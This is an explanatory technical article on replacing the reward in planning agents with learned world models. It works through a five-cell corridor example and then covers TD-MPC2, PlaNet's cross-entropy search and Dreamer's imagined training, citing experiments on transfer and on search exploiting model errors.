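# Replacing the reward in planning agents with learned world models: PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero

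## World models, planners and what replacing the reward means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from a numerical reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a function fitted to data that predicts what follows from an action. They can use it to compare several courses of action before taking any of them. Because the model describes the environment and the reward describes the task, a designer might hope to give the agent a new task through a reward swap, which means changing the reward and keeping the model. How well this works depends on what the designers trained the model to predict, which data they used, and how much the agent's other parts still reflect the old task.

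The question also bears on whether an AI's competence can be separated from its goal. Proposals to align an AI by replacing its planner's objective depend on this separation.

### The parts of a planning agent

At each time step, the agent takes an action in the current state, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

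A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, discounted in this way, for one reward and one way of behaving. For the best possible behaviour it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, R is the reward, and E is the average over the next states that the transition model allows. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Changing R may change every V, but it doesn't change the transition probabilities.

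Planning means using a model to work out what to do. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. The agent can query any state and action in any order, and return to the same state to try something else, which is rarely possible in the real world. They also distinguish pure planners from learning agents. A pure planner stores a solution only for the states around the current one and then discards it, while a learning agent stores a global solution, a policy or value function covering all states, which remains even after the reward that produced it is replaced. Most modern agents with world models both plan and learn a global solution.

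Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses "world model" more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Planning needs the narrower kind that takes an action as input. Zhu's formal set-up separates the two parts involved in replacing a reward, giving each task its own reward function while the transition probabilities depend only on the environment.

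Modern world models usually work on a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation, rather than on raw images. Generating sequences of latent states without acting in the real environment is called imagination. PlaNet searches over actions inside a model that predicts images, Dreamer trains a policy inside its world model, and MuZero searches with a model trained only to predict reward, value and policy.

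### A corridor with five cells

An agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Cells 1 and 5 are terminal, so the episode ends when the agent enters either one. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0. The discount factor is 0.9. From cell 4, one step right earns the reward, so V(4) = 1. Each additional step from the reward multiplies the value by 0.9, so V(3) = 0.9 and V(2) = 0.81.

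If the reward moves to cell 1, the transition model is as accurate as before, so the agent can compute new values without any new experience of the corridor. Solving the Bellman equation again with the new reward gives V(2) = 1, V(3) = 0.9 and V(4) = 0.81, and an agent that follows these values walks left from every cell.

Suppose instead that the designer changes the reward but doesn't update the value function. An agent that looks one step ahead scores each action as the new reward for that step plus 0.9 times the old value of the cell it leads to. In cell 3, left scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and right scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent goes right. In cell 4, right scores 0 because it leads to a terminal cell that no longer gives a reward, while left scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent goes left. It therefore moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever and reaches neither the old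 goal nor the new one.

Planning two steps ahead fixes this. From cell 3, moving left twice collects the new reward on the second step and scores 0.9. The best plan that starts by moving right ends back in cell 3 and scores 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. From cell 4, the new reward is more than two steps away, and the best two-step plan is to move left and then right, back to cell 4. But the agent carries out only the first step and then plans again from cell 3, where looking two steps ahead is enough to find the new reward.

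| Cell | Old value | Value for the new reward | One-step choice with old values | Two-step choice with old values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | left (1 against 0.81) | left (1 against 0.81) |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | right (0.9 against 0.729) | left (0.9 against 0.729) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | left (0.81 against 0) | left (0.81 against 0) |

How far ahead an agent must search to overcome its old values depends on its distance from the new reward. In a corridor of 101 cells with the new reward at one end, an agent in the middle would have to search fifty steps ahead to take that reward into account. With any shallower search, its choice would still depend on the old values.

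### Where a goal can sit

The value function is one of five places where an old goal can remain after the reward is replaced. TD-MPC2, a control agent that Hansen and colleagues published in 2024, is a useful example because it keeps most of them as separate parts. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists its components as an encoder that turns observations into latent states, a model of how latent states change, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy prior.

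A reward swap replaces the reward predictor, which estimates reward from the latent state. Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function is technically part of the model, though usually the easier part to learn, since it adds only one number to the prediction. "Keeping the model" therefore has to mean keeping the transition part. The new reward must be a function of the model's outputs, and people can seldom interpret latent states, so a designer will often have to train a new reward predictor on examples instead of writing one by hand.

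TD-MPC2 scores a sequence of actions by adding the predicted rewards over a short horizon to the estimated value of the state at the end. If the reward predictor is new but the value function is old, the score reflects the new goal up to the horizon and the old goal beyond it, as it did in the corridor.

A policy trained on the old reward obviously keeps the old behaviour, but a policy prior is easier to overlook. A policy prior is a learned policy used to choose which actions a search tries first. In TD-MPC2, it learns to favour actions that the value function rates highly, so it takes on the old goal from the value function. For example, suppose a prior from the old corridor task gives "left" a probability of 5 per cent. A search that drew its candidate plans from that prior alone would try left-left once in 400 draws on average, so the agent might never consider that plan even though it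 would get the top score.

The latent state can also carry the influence of the old reward, though less visibly. What it retains depends on the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. A loss based on reconstructing images pushes the model to keep whatever is in the picture. With a loss built only from reward and value, nothing pushes the model to keep a detail that never affected the old reward. If the latent state has dropped the colour of a door, no new reward predictor can reward the agent for finding the red one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information a value can leave out. In a deterministic maze with one goal, the best achievable value of a state is the discount factor raised to the power of its distance from the goal (the corridor's values have the same form, shifted by one step). Two cells at equal distance have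 equal value, so the values show whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal but not which of the two cells it leads to. A model that confuses the cells can still be value-equivalent, meaning that it gives correct value calculations for a chosen set of policies and functions. If the goal moves next to one of those cells, the confusion starts to harm planning.

Many different models support equally good decisions under one reward, and this freedom can also be useful. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023) uses it to look for a model that also generalises to changed rewards. This requires the designer to plan for the change of reward during training.

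The last place is the data. An agent that soon learned to walk right from cell 3 may hardly ever have stood in cell 2, so its model's predictions there are close to guesses. Rawat compares this to what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which an agent holds the model that best fits the data its own policy generates and acts optimally on that model. Its actions then never produce evidence against the model, and more data of the same kind does not help. The gap may be harmless under the old reward, but a new reward can lead the agent into states where the model predicts poorly.

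A world model limited by neither a narrow latent state nor narrow data would be goal-neutral, meaning accurate enough to plan well for any reward. One attempt to get closer to this is reward-free training, which leaves the task reward out of both the data and the losses. The data may still not cover what a later task needs.

### Three strengths of reward swap

Results reported as "transfer to a new reward" vary considerably in difficulty. In the hardest version, the search uses the new reward immediately and the agent acts on it without further learning. Anything else the search uses must then be independent of the old goal, or its influence must be weak enough for the search to override, as with two-step lookahead in the corridor.

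A designer can also discard the old policy and value function and train new ones in imagination. This takes computation but no new contact with the environment, so it still counts as zero-shot, meaning that the agent performs a new task with no new experience. Recomputing the corridor's values was a small example. The method has been available in principle since 1990, when Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, a class of agents that learn alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. As Rawat explains, Dyna applies the same value update to real and simulated steps. A designer could therefore change the reward attached to the simulated steps, let the updates run, and get values for the new task. However, nothing in this process checks the model, so if it is wrong about cell 2, the new policy will be wrong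 there too.

The mildest version is few-shot: the agent can gather some new real experience after the reward changes. This data can repair the model where the old task left it poor. Success is therefore weaker evidence that the original model was good, since an agent with a bad model would also improve in time. The informative comparison is between how fast this agent learns the new task and how fast an agent learns it from scratch.

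Most early work is of this few-shot kind. Moerland and colleagues trace the first description of model transfer under a changed reward to Atkeson and Santamaría's *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997). The task was to swing a pendulum upright, and the experimenters changed the reward after 100 trials. The agent with a model adapted much faster than the one that learned directly, and used less data from the real environment.

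Sutton and Pinette (1985) did something similar twelve years earlier in *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*. They let a small neural network wander at random through a simulated maze with no reward, then introduced a reward at one location. The system solved the maze much more quickly than it did without the exploration period. They modelled the design on "latent learning" experiments, in which animals learn a good deal about their surroundings without being rewarded. The maze experiment added a reward rather than replacing one, but it separates learning the world from learning the task just as clearly.

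Later studies differed in how much the agent keeps when the reward changes. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) keeps the dynamics module, retrains the reward module on the same internal representation, and learns a new value function and policy. In *Imagined Value Gradients*, Byravan, Springenberg and colleagues (2019) reused models learned from camera images and a robot's own joint readings on manipulation tasks with different rewards, and the agent learned significantly faster than strong baselines. *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation* (2020) turned a forward-walking task into a backward-walking one by flipping the sign of the speed in the reward, keeping the learned model and all the collected data but discarding the old policy. None of these agents acted on a new reward without further training, and the two studies that describe the procedure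 in detail both replaced the old policy.

Successor features fall between a value function and a model. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) splits the value function into a part that depends on the dynamics and a part that depends on the reward. The first part predicts how much of each feature of the environment the agent will meet if it follows a given policy, and the second is a set of weights for how much each feature is worth. A new reward then needs only new weights. Moerland and colleagues judge that such methods adapt only partially, and the corridor shows why. The stored predictions describe the old policy, which always goes right. With the reward at cell 1, they correctly give "left" the higher score in cell 2, where that one step earns the reward. In cell 3 they score both directions at zero, because the old policy would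 turn round after the first step left and never reach the reward. Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by using a set of stored policies instead of one.

### Competence apart from the goal

Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) addresses the remaining case, recovering a model from a policy and its goals. It proves that any agent that performs close enough to the optimum on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if no one built one in. The error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals, or how many steps of planning they require. The original proof assumed that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even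 under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

Letcher and colleagues tested a related idea. They trained a model-free agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, extracted a world model from its value estimates, and trained new policies entirely inside that model. The policies were close to optimal on three goals the agent had never pursued, including reaching a certain joint velocity. In a second environment, a car in a valley, they extracted models from one agent trained on position goals and another trained on velocity goals. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so the agents had learned nearly the same model, with nearly the same errors, despite their different goals.

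This is fairly strong evidence that an agent's competence can be separated from its goal, at least in small deterministic environments and for agents trained on several goals. The evidence is weaker for agents trained on a single reward. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the values for almost any one reward are enough to recover the dynamics. But for any number of states from four upwards, there are stochastic environments whose dynamics cannot be recovered from the values for one reward, even given the values of every policy at every discount factor. An agent with an explicit world model has other sources of information, and how much of the environment it captures then depends on what else its designers train the model to predict.

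## PlaNet: searching over actions inside a model that predicts images

PlaNet, short for Deep Planning Network, learns a world model but has no policy or value function. This makes it the simplest case for a reward swap, because few of its parts can depend on the old reward. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) tested it on six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged walker walk. The agent sees only 64-by-64-pixel camera images. At each step, it searches for a good sequence of actions inside its world model, takes the first action and searches again from the next image.

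### The world model

One image isn't enough to plan from. It doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and in the cart task the cart can leave the picture altogether. The latent state therefore has to combine the current image with a memory of earlier ones. PlaNet does this with a recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into a deterministic part h and a random part s:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

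sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ)

The function f is a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own output back in at the next step. It computes the 200 numbers in h from the previous latent state and the previous action a. A second network computes a mean and a spread from h for each of the 30 numbers in s, and the model draws each number at random from the resulting distribution.

Three more networks connect the latent state to images and rewards. The encoder takes hₜ and the new image oₜ and outputs a better-informed distribution over the random part, q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ). The agent uses this distribution whenever it has a real image, but imagined steps have no image, so the model uses p(sₜ | hₜ) for those. An image decoder reconstructs the image from hₜ and sₜ, and a reward predictor estimates the reward from the same two inputs.

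Hafner and colleagues also tried each part of the latent state alone. A purely random model has difficulty carrying information across many steps. A purely deterministic model can represent only one future for each sequence of actions, and they argue that a planner can easily exploit its inaccuracies. The agent did not learn without the random part. They suggest that the randomness may also add a safety margin, because it favours action sequences that still work when the prediction is slightly wrong.

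### The training loss

All these networks learn together, from stretches of 50 consecutive steps of stored experience. Leaving out constants, the loss is a sum over time steps of three terms:

½‖oₜ − ôₜ‖² + ½(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² + KL[ q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ) ]

The first term is the squared difference between the real image and the decoder's reconstruction. The second is the squared error of the predicted reward.

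The third term trains the model to predict. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution, which uses the new image, with the prediction made without it. Reducing this term brings the prediction closer to what the image will show and discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable details. Hafner and colleagues apply no penalty below 3 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so the latent state can still hold a little unpredictable detail.

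Only the second term contains the task reward. An image has 12,288 numbers and the reward is a single number, so most of what the latent state must account for is unrelated to the task. But the reward term still influences the latent state, so PlaNet's training is not reward-free.

### The cross-entropy method

PlaNet plans with the cross-entropy method, a search that repeatedly samples candidates and moves towards the best ones. For each action the agent takes, the search runs as follows:

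1. Start with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 for every action in a plan of 12 actions.
2. Draw 1,000 plans from this distribution.
3. Run each plan through the world model once and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the 100 plans with the highest totals, and set the distribution's mean and spread to match them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 10 rounds, then carry out the first action of the final mean.

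The agent thus evaluates 10,000 plans before each action. The reward predictor works directly on the latent state, so the agent never decodes an image while planning. After the next real image arrives, the search restarts from mean 0 and variance 1, without reusing the previous plan.

PlaNet starts with five episodes of random actions. It then alternates between 100 updates of the model and one new episode, in which it plans with the current model and adds some noise to its actions. After 1,000 episodes, it scored 662 on making a simulated cheetah run. D4PG, a strong agent without a world model, scored 524 on the same task after 100,000 episodes. But on spinning an object with a robot finger, PlaNet scored 700 and D4PG scored 985.

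Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search on the true simulator, which shows how much the learned model's errors lowered the scores. The cheetah score was 656, almost the same as with the learned model, while the finger score rose from 700 to 825. The model was therefore good enough for some of the tasks it had trained on, but these results don't show how good it would be for another reward.

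### What a reward swap changes

To give a trained PlaNet agent a new reward, a designer first labels each step of the stored experience with the reward it would have earned under the new task. The designer then trains a new reward predictor on these labels, with the rest of the world model frozen. The agent then runs the same search with the new predictor.

| Part of PlaNet | After the reward swap |
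|---|---|
| Encoder and transition model | Unchanged |
| Image decoder | Unchanged, and not used in planning |
| Stored images and actions | Unchanged, with new reward labels |
| Reward predictor | Replaced |
| Cross-entropy search | Unchanged, with no learned parts |
| Policy, policy prior and value function | None to replace |

This is the hardest case of replacing the reward. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) used the same labelling procedure with PlaNet's world model, but trained a policy on trajectories predicted by the model instead of searching over actions.

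Hafner and colleagues note that learned dynamics could transfer to other tasks in the same environment, but none of their experiments replaces a trained agent's reward. The closest experiment trains a single agent on all six tasks at once. The agent isn't told which task it is facing, and it learns to solve all six, though more slowly than six separate agents. This shows that one world model can cover several very different environments, but it is little evidence about reward swaps. Each task has its own body and look, so the image reveals which reward applies, and the agent never has to pursue two different goals in the same environment. It also trains on all six rewards from the start, so none is new at test time.

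A similar planner provides more direct evidence. In *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Nagabandi, Konolige and colleagues (2019) trained a model of a simulated five-fingered hand that rotates two balls in its palm. Their agent also has no policy or value function, and plans 7 steps ahead with 700 candidate plans. After training on anticlockwise rotation, the agent could use the same model to rotate the balls clockwise, move a single ball to a chosen place or put the hand in a given pose, without further training. Nagabandi and colleagues show this in a video but give no success rates for the new tasks.

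Swapping the reward was also easier than it would be for PlaNet. The model worked on measured quantities, such as the positions of the balls, and the reward was a formula based on those quantities. The designers could change the formula without training a new reward predictor.

### Where the swap can fail

A new reward predictor can only use information that the latent state contains. Hafner and colleagues froze a trained PlaNet model and trained small networks to read the simulator's true positions and velocities from its latent states. These networks recovered most of the information, even from states predicted beyond the planning horizon, so a new reward that depends on position or speed should be learnable. Small objects are more likely to be missing from the latent state. An object of two by two pixels makes up about 0.1 per cent of the image, so omitting it barely changes the reconstruction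 term. If the new task is to pick up that object, the latent state may contain no information about it.

The second limit is the horizon. Each of the 12 planned actions lasts for several simulator steps, from 2 in the walker and finger tasks to 8 in the cart task. A plan therefore covers between 24 and 96 simulator steps, and the search ignores any reward beyond that. In the corridor of 101 cells, every 12-step plan from the middle would score zero, so the search couldn't rank the plans and the agent would wander. Old values cause a different failure, in which they pull the agent back to its old goal.

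Planning further ahead only partly solves the problem of distant rewards. When Hafner and colleagues varied the horizon on the cheetah task, using the true simulator, plans of about 8 actions worked best. Six actions were too few, and much longer plans did worse because the search had too many possibilities to cover. Hafner and colleagues propose learning a value function to estimate the reward beyond the horizon. That would help, but it would bring back a part that a designer has to replace whenever the reward changes.

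The training data may be the most serious limit on replacing the reward. After the first five episodes, PlaNet collects data by planning for the old reward. This helps with the old task, since an agent that collected data only by acting randomly did worse on all six tasks, and three of them required planned data. But planning for the old reward also leaves the model with little experience of anything the old task didn't require.

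Sekar and colleagues took a simulated cheetah agent whose data came only from running forward and asked it to run backward, flip forward and flip backward, with no new experience. It failed at all three, doing about as well as an agent that had explored at random. Their agent used a trained policy where PlaNet would search, but a search would face the same gaps in the data. The reward for running backward is also zero whenever the cheetah moves forward, so nearly every step from a good forward runner gets the label zero, and a reward predictor trained on those labels has very few examples of running backward. PlaNet itself failed to adapt in the LoCA experiments, which change the reward in only one part of the environment.

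### Why search finds the model's errors

A model that is accurate on average can still mislead a planner. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. The chosen plan therefore tends to be overrated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out the size of this effect for a simple case. If the candidate plans are about equally good in reality, and their prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best-looking of N plans appears better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). With PlaNet's 10,000 plans, that comes to 4.3σ.

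The formula assumes a fixed set of candidates, but the cross-entropy method samples each new round near the best-scoring candidates from the last one. If those early scores are too high, later rounds can concentrate on the same error. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) concludes that a good predicted outcome is not enough evidence that a plan will work.

Swapping the reward makes PlaNet's search more likely to choose plans that the model overrates. During normal training, these errors tend to be corrected because the agent tries an overrated plan, stores the disappointing result and retrains the model on it. When the designer swaps the reward and allows no new experience, this correction stops just as the search begins to consider different plans. The new reward predictor also adds its own errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*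 (2025) describes how optimised plans lead a model into latent states that it rarely or never encountered in training. Its remedy is to run those plans in a simulator and retrain the model on the results, which restores the correction but requires new experience.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in planners that, like PlaNet, have no value function. These planners score a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to a goal image, instead of by reward. In a task where an agent has to get through a door in a wall, the plan found by the cross-entropy method succeeded in 56 per cent of problems after 11 rounds of search, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted result kept improving over the 30 rounds. The final plan failed on about half of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

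The cause was a fault in the training data. The stored positions changed by only half as much as the images showed, so the model underestimated how far each action moves the agent. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, but the fault still showed up in the search. Correcting the positions and retraining reduced the share of lost problems from 52 to 5 per cent.

Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, Tian and colleagues found that the final plan failed on between 0 and 68 per cent of the problems an earlier plan had solved. PlaNet is partly protected because it stops after 10 rounds and replans at every step. On the door task, a planner that also stopped after 10 rounds and could replan once reached 88 per cent success. But replanning didn't remove the problem in every task. When a robot arm had to move a cube, success with replanning rose from 70 to 81 per cent after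 Tian and colleagues added a penalty for plans whose actions didn't match the predicted movement.

More search fixes only some failures. Jia and colleagues separated cases where the planner never tried a good plan from cases where it scored bad plans too highly. When pushing a block into position, 17 of 20 failures were of the first kind. The model would have given a known solution a better score if the search had tried it. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the model was at fault. The distance to the goal image distinguished success from failure well when computed from the real outcome (0.94, where 0.5 is chance), but hardly at all when computed from the model's prediction (0.54). After a reward swap that takes the agent into unfamiliar states, the second kind of failure seems more likely, and extra computation would do little to prevent it.

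A stronger search doesn't always exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the reward several planners predicted with the reward they received. When planning 10 steps ahead, all of them overestimated the reward by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19. These planners add a learned value at the end of each plan, and the way that value was trained is expected to produce some optimism.

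### Search with an accurate model

If model errors were the whole problem, a sufficiently accurate model would make search safe. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argue that it isn't that simple. Their first argument assumes a perfect model. An agent has to choose the one correct action out of A at each of n steps, and any mistake ends its chances of reward. If it tries m random plans, the probability of finding the correct one is

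1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 possible actions at each step, the chance that 1,000 random plans include a particular plan is 63 per cent if plans are 3 steps long and about one in ten million if they are 10 steps long.

Their main experiment uses learned models. The agent MR.Q learns to predict the results of its actions, but only to form a useful internal representation, and it chooses actions with a policy. Chang and colleagues made it choose actions by search instead, using TD-MPC2's procedure and looking three steps ahead. Performance fell in 16 of 17 environments. In TD-MPC2, search improved performance in 12 of the 17, although the two agents' models were about equally accurate.

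Chang and colleagues blame overestimated values. With search, MR.Q scores plans as TD-MPC2 does, using a learned value for the final state. When search chooses the actions in the real environment, the data come from the search, but the value function is trained to evaluate the policy's actions. Those actions are poorly represented in the data, and the value function often rates them too highly. Consistent with this, adding search to MR.Q raised the overestimation in nearly every environment, and search helped only in the one where overestimation was lowest. To counter the overestimation, they trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate. On one group of standard tasks, adding search had lowered the average score from 1.46 to 0.67, and this change raised it to 1.54.

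This explanation doesn't apply directly to PlaNet, which has no value function whose estimates could be too high and no policy whose actions could differ from the search's. The argument about random plans applies in a weaker form, because the cross-entropy method can improve on partly successful plans, which is why it beats purely random search on all six of PlaNet's tasks. When the reward is all or nothing, there may be no partly successful plans to improve on, and a new reward may well be all or nothing.

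More generally, search favours whatever a learned function overrates, and this applies to PlaNet's reward predictor and transition model as much as to a value function. Pessimism can help here too. On the door task, Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five versions of the model disagreed, and success rose from 39 to 61 per cent without any value function. For a reward swap, a designer could similarly train several new reward predictors and use the lowest estimate. That would make the agent more cautious about states its data don't cover, but it could also keep the agent from the new goal if the goal lies in one of them.

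## Dreamer: a policy trained inside the world model

Dreamer has the same kind of world model as PlaNet, but it chooses actions with a learned policy instead of searching for them. It trains the policy network, called the actor, and a value network, called the critic, on imagined sequences. The critic estimates the distant rewards that PlaNet's 12-action plans left out. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the agent, and DreamerV2 followed in 2020, DreamerV3 in 2023 and Dreamer 4 in 2025.

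From the first version to DreamerV3, the trained agent acts by running the actor on the current latent state, without search. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) call this acting "without lookahead" in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It makes swapping the reward harder than in PlaNet, where a new reward predictor takes effect in the next search. Replacing only the reward predictor in a trained Dreamer agent doesn't change its behavior, because the actor doesn't use the reward predictor when it acts.

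### Learning from imagined sequences

DreamerV3 trains its actor and critic as follows:

1. Take latent states from stored experience as starting points.
2. From each one, let the actor choose an action and let the world model predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Repeat this for 15 steps.
3. Compute a target return, an estimate of total future reward, for each imagined state.
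4. Train the critic to predict these returns.
5. Make an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower.

The target return combines the predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates. In the form that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) give in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the DreamerV2 paper, it is

Rₜ = rₜ + γₜ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

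Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and λ is 0.95. The discount γₜ falls towards zero when the model predicts the episode will end. At the last imagined step, the critic's estimate replaces all later rewards.

The versions differ in how they train the actor. The first version works backwards through the predicted states, rewards and values to find how a small change in each action would change the return. DreamerV2 does this for continuous control but uses the method in step 5 for Atari games, and DreamerV3 uses that method for both.

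The critic strongly influences what the actor learns. DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so if an agent earned the same reward at every step, the first 15 steps would supply only about 4 per cent of the discounted total, and the critic would have to estimate the other 96 per cent. A designer who replaced the reward predictor but kept the old critic fixed would therefore train the new actor mostly on the old goal.

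With a new critic, Dreamer can handle distant rewards that PlaNet's search would miss. In the corridor of 101 cells, imagined sequences that start near the new reward reach it first, so the critic learns to assign high values to the cells around it. Sequences from further away then reach those cells, and the value spreads back to the middle. But imagined sequences start only from stored states and last 15 steps, so none will reach the new reward if the agent has never been near it.

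### What a reward swap costs

| Part of DreamerV3 | After the reward swap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and transition model | Unchanged | None |
| Stored experience | Relabelled | A reward label for every stored step |
| Reward predictor | Retrained | A little computation |
| Continue predictor | Retrained if the new task ends episodes differently | New labels for where episodes end |
| Critic and actor | Replaced | Many imagined sequences |

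The swap is zero-shot, but labelling the stored steps with the new reward may take a lot of work. In a simulator, a short program can compute the reward for every step, but a robot's camera images don't come with rewards. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a paper on robot policies, uses a small classifier to predict from the latent state of a frozen world model whether the robot has completed the task, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. An imagined sequence ends once the classifier's confidence exceeds 90 per cent, so the policy can't keep collecting reward after finishing.

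Training the new actor and critic takes most of the computation. Over a full training run on one Atari game, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined states but only 50 million real inputs, a ratio of nearly 10,000 to 1. This took under ten days on one graphics processor because DreamerV2 imagines states without generating images, and because its actor and critic have only 1 million parameters each, compared with 20 million in the world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports training times on a single processor of 0.1 days for a simulated control task with camera images, 7.7 days for an Atari game and 8.9 days for Minecraft. These figures include training the world model, so replacing only the actor and critic should usually take less time.

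As with PlaNet, no new experience corrects the model's errors after a zero-shot swap, and the actor can learn to exploit them. Some world models may be too inaccurate to use this method at all. *Dream to Remember* trains no reward model for its second world model, A2World, because A2World isn't accurate enough for training a policy.

### How much the reward shapes the latent state

The old reward can influence the world model through the training loss and the data. DreamerV3's loss has the same three main terms as PlaNet's, and each produces gradients used to adjust the network. Gradients from DreamerV3's critic can also shape the latent state.

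Hafner and colleagues tested how much each source of gradients matters to DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In one version, they stopped the reward and value gradients from changing the latent state, though the reward and value predictions still learned from it. In the other, they did the same with the image reconstruction gradients. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, and the reward and value gradients improved it further on some tasks. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without average scores.

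The DreamerV2 paper reports scores for its version of the experiment, run on 55 Atari games. It blocked only the reward gradients or the image gradients, because the critic did not influence the latent state in that version. In the first two columns below, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is that of a professional games tester. For the last column, each score is compared with the human world record and capped at 1 before averaging.

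| DreamerV2 | Median | Mean | Capped mean against the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| Reward gradients blocked | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| Image gradients blocked | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Without image gradients, the agent did worse on 51 of the 55 games. Without reward gradients, it did worse on 22, better on 15 and about the same on 18. Removing reward gradients also lowered the mean score sharply, but this is weak evidence that they matter, because a few games with enormous scores dominate the mean. The median barely changed. Removing layer normalisation, a technical feature unrelated to the reward, lowered the mean just as much and also left the median almost unchanged.

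Hafner and colleagues suggest that a latent state not trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations. The experiment doesn't test this, since each agent played for the same reward throughout. It does show that a latent state shaped mainly by images contains enough information to play most of these games well, even though it wasn't trained to favour what earns points, which is encouraging for replacing the reward.

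As with PlaNet, reconstruction can miss small objects. DreamerV2 matched or beat the comparison agents on most games but did worse on Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball is a single pixel.

Reconstructing images can also use up the model's capacity on visually striking details that don't affect the task, as the Zenke Lab (2026) notes in *New paper: Dreamer-CDP*. The lab's variant of Dreamer learns without reconstruction. Earlier variants that did so had consistently performed worse on difficult benchmarks. Dropping irrelevant details helps with a single task, but those details may matter if the reward later changes.

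Blocking the reward gradients doesn't stop the reward from influencing the data the agent collects, and that influence alone can make a reward swap fail, as it did with Sekar and colleagues' cheetah. DreamerV2 also fails to adapt in the LoCA experiments.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recorded play

Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of people. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of Minecraft play that OpenAI had collected from paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent never played the game during training, so it had no influence on the data.

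Its training has three phases. In the first, the world model learns to predict video from earlier frames and actions, without using rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore describes the model as trained on reward-free video.

The second phase introduces 20 tasks, such as mining a log, crafting a furnace and mining a diamond. The recordings include game events, so Hafner and colleagues could give a reward of 1 wherever a player completed a task and 0 elsewhere. The network receives a label for the current task and learns to predict that task's reward. It also learns to imitate the players from sequences in which they completed one of the tasks.

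The third phase freezes the world model and uses a new critic to improve the policy on imagined trajectories. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates the players.

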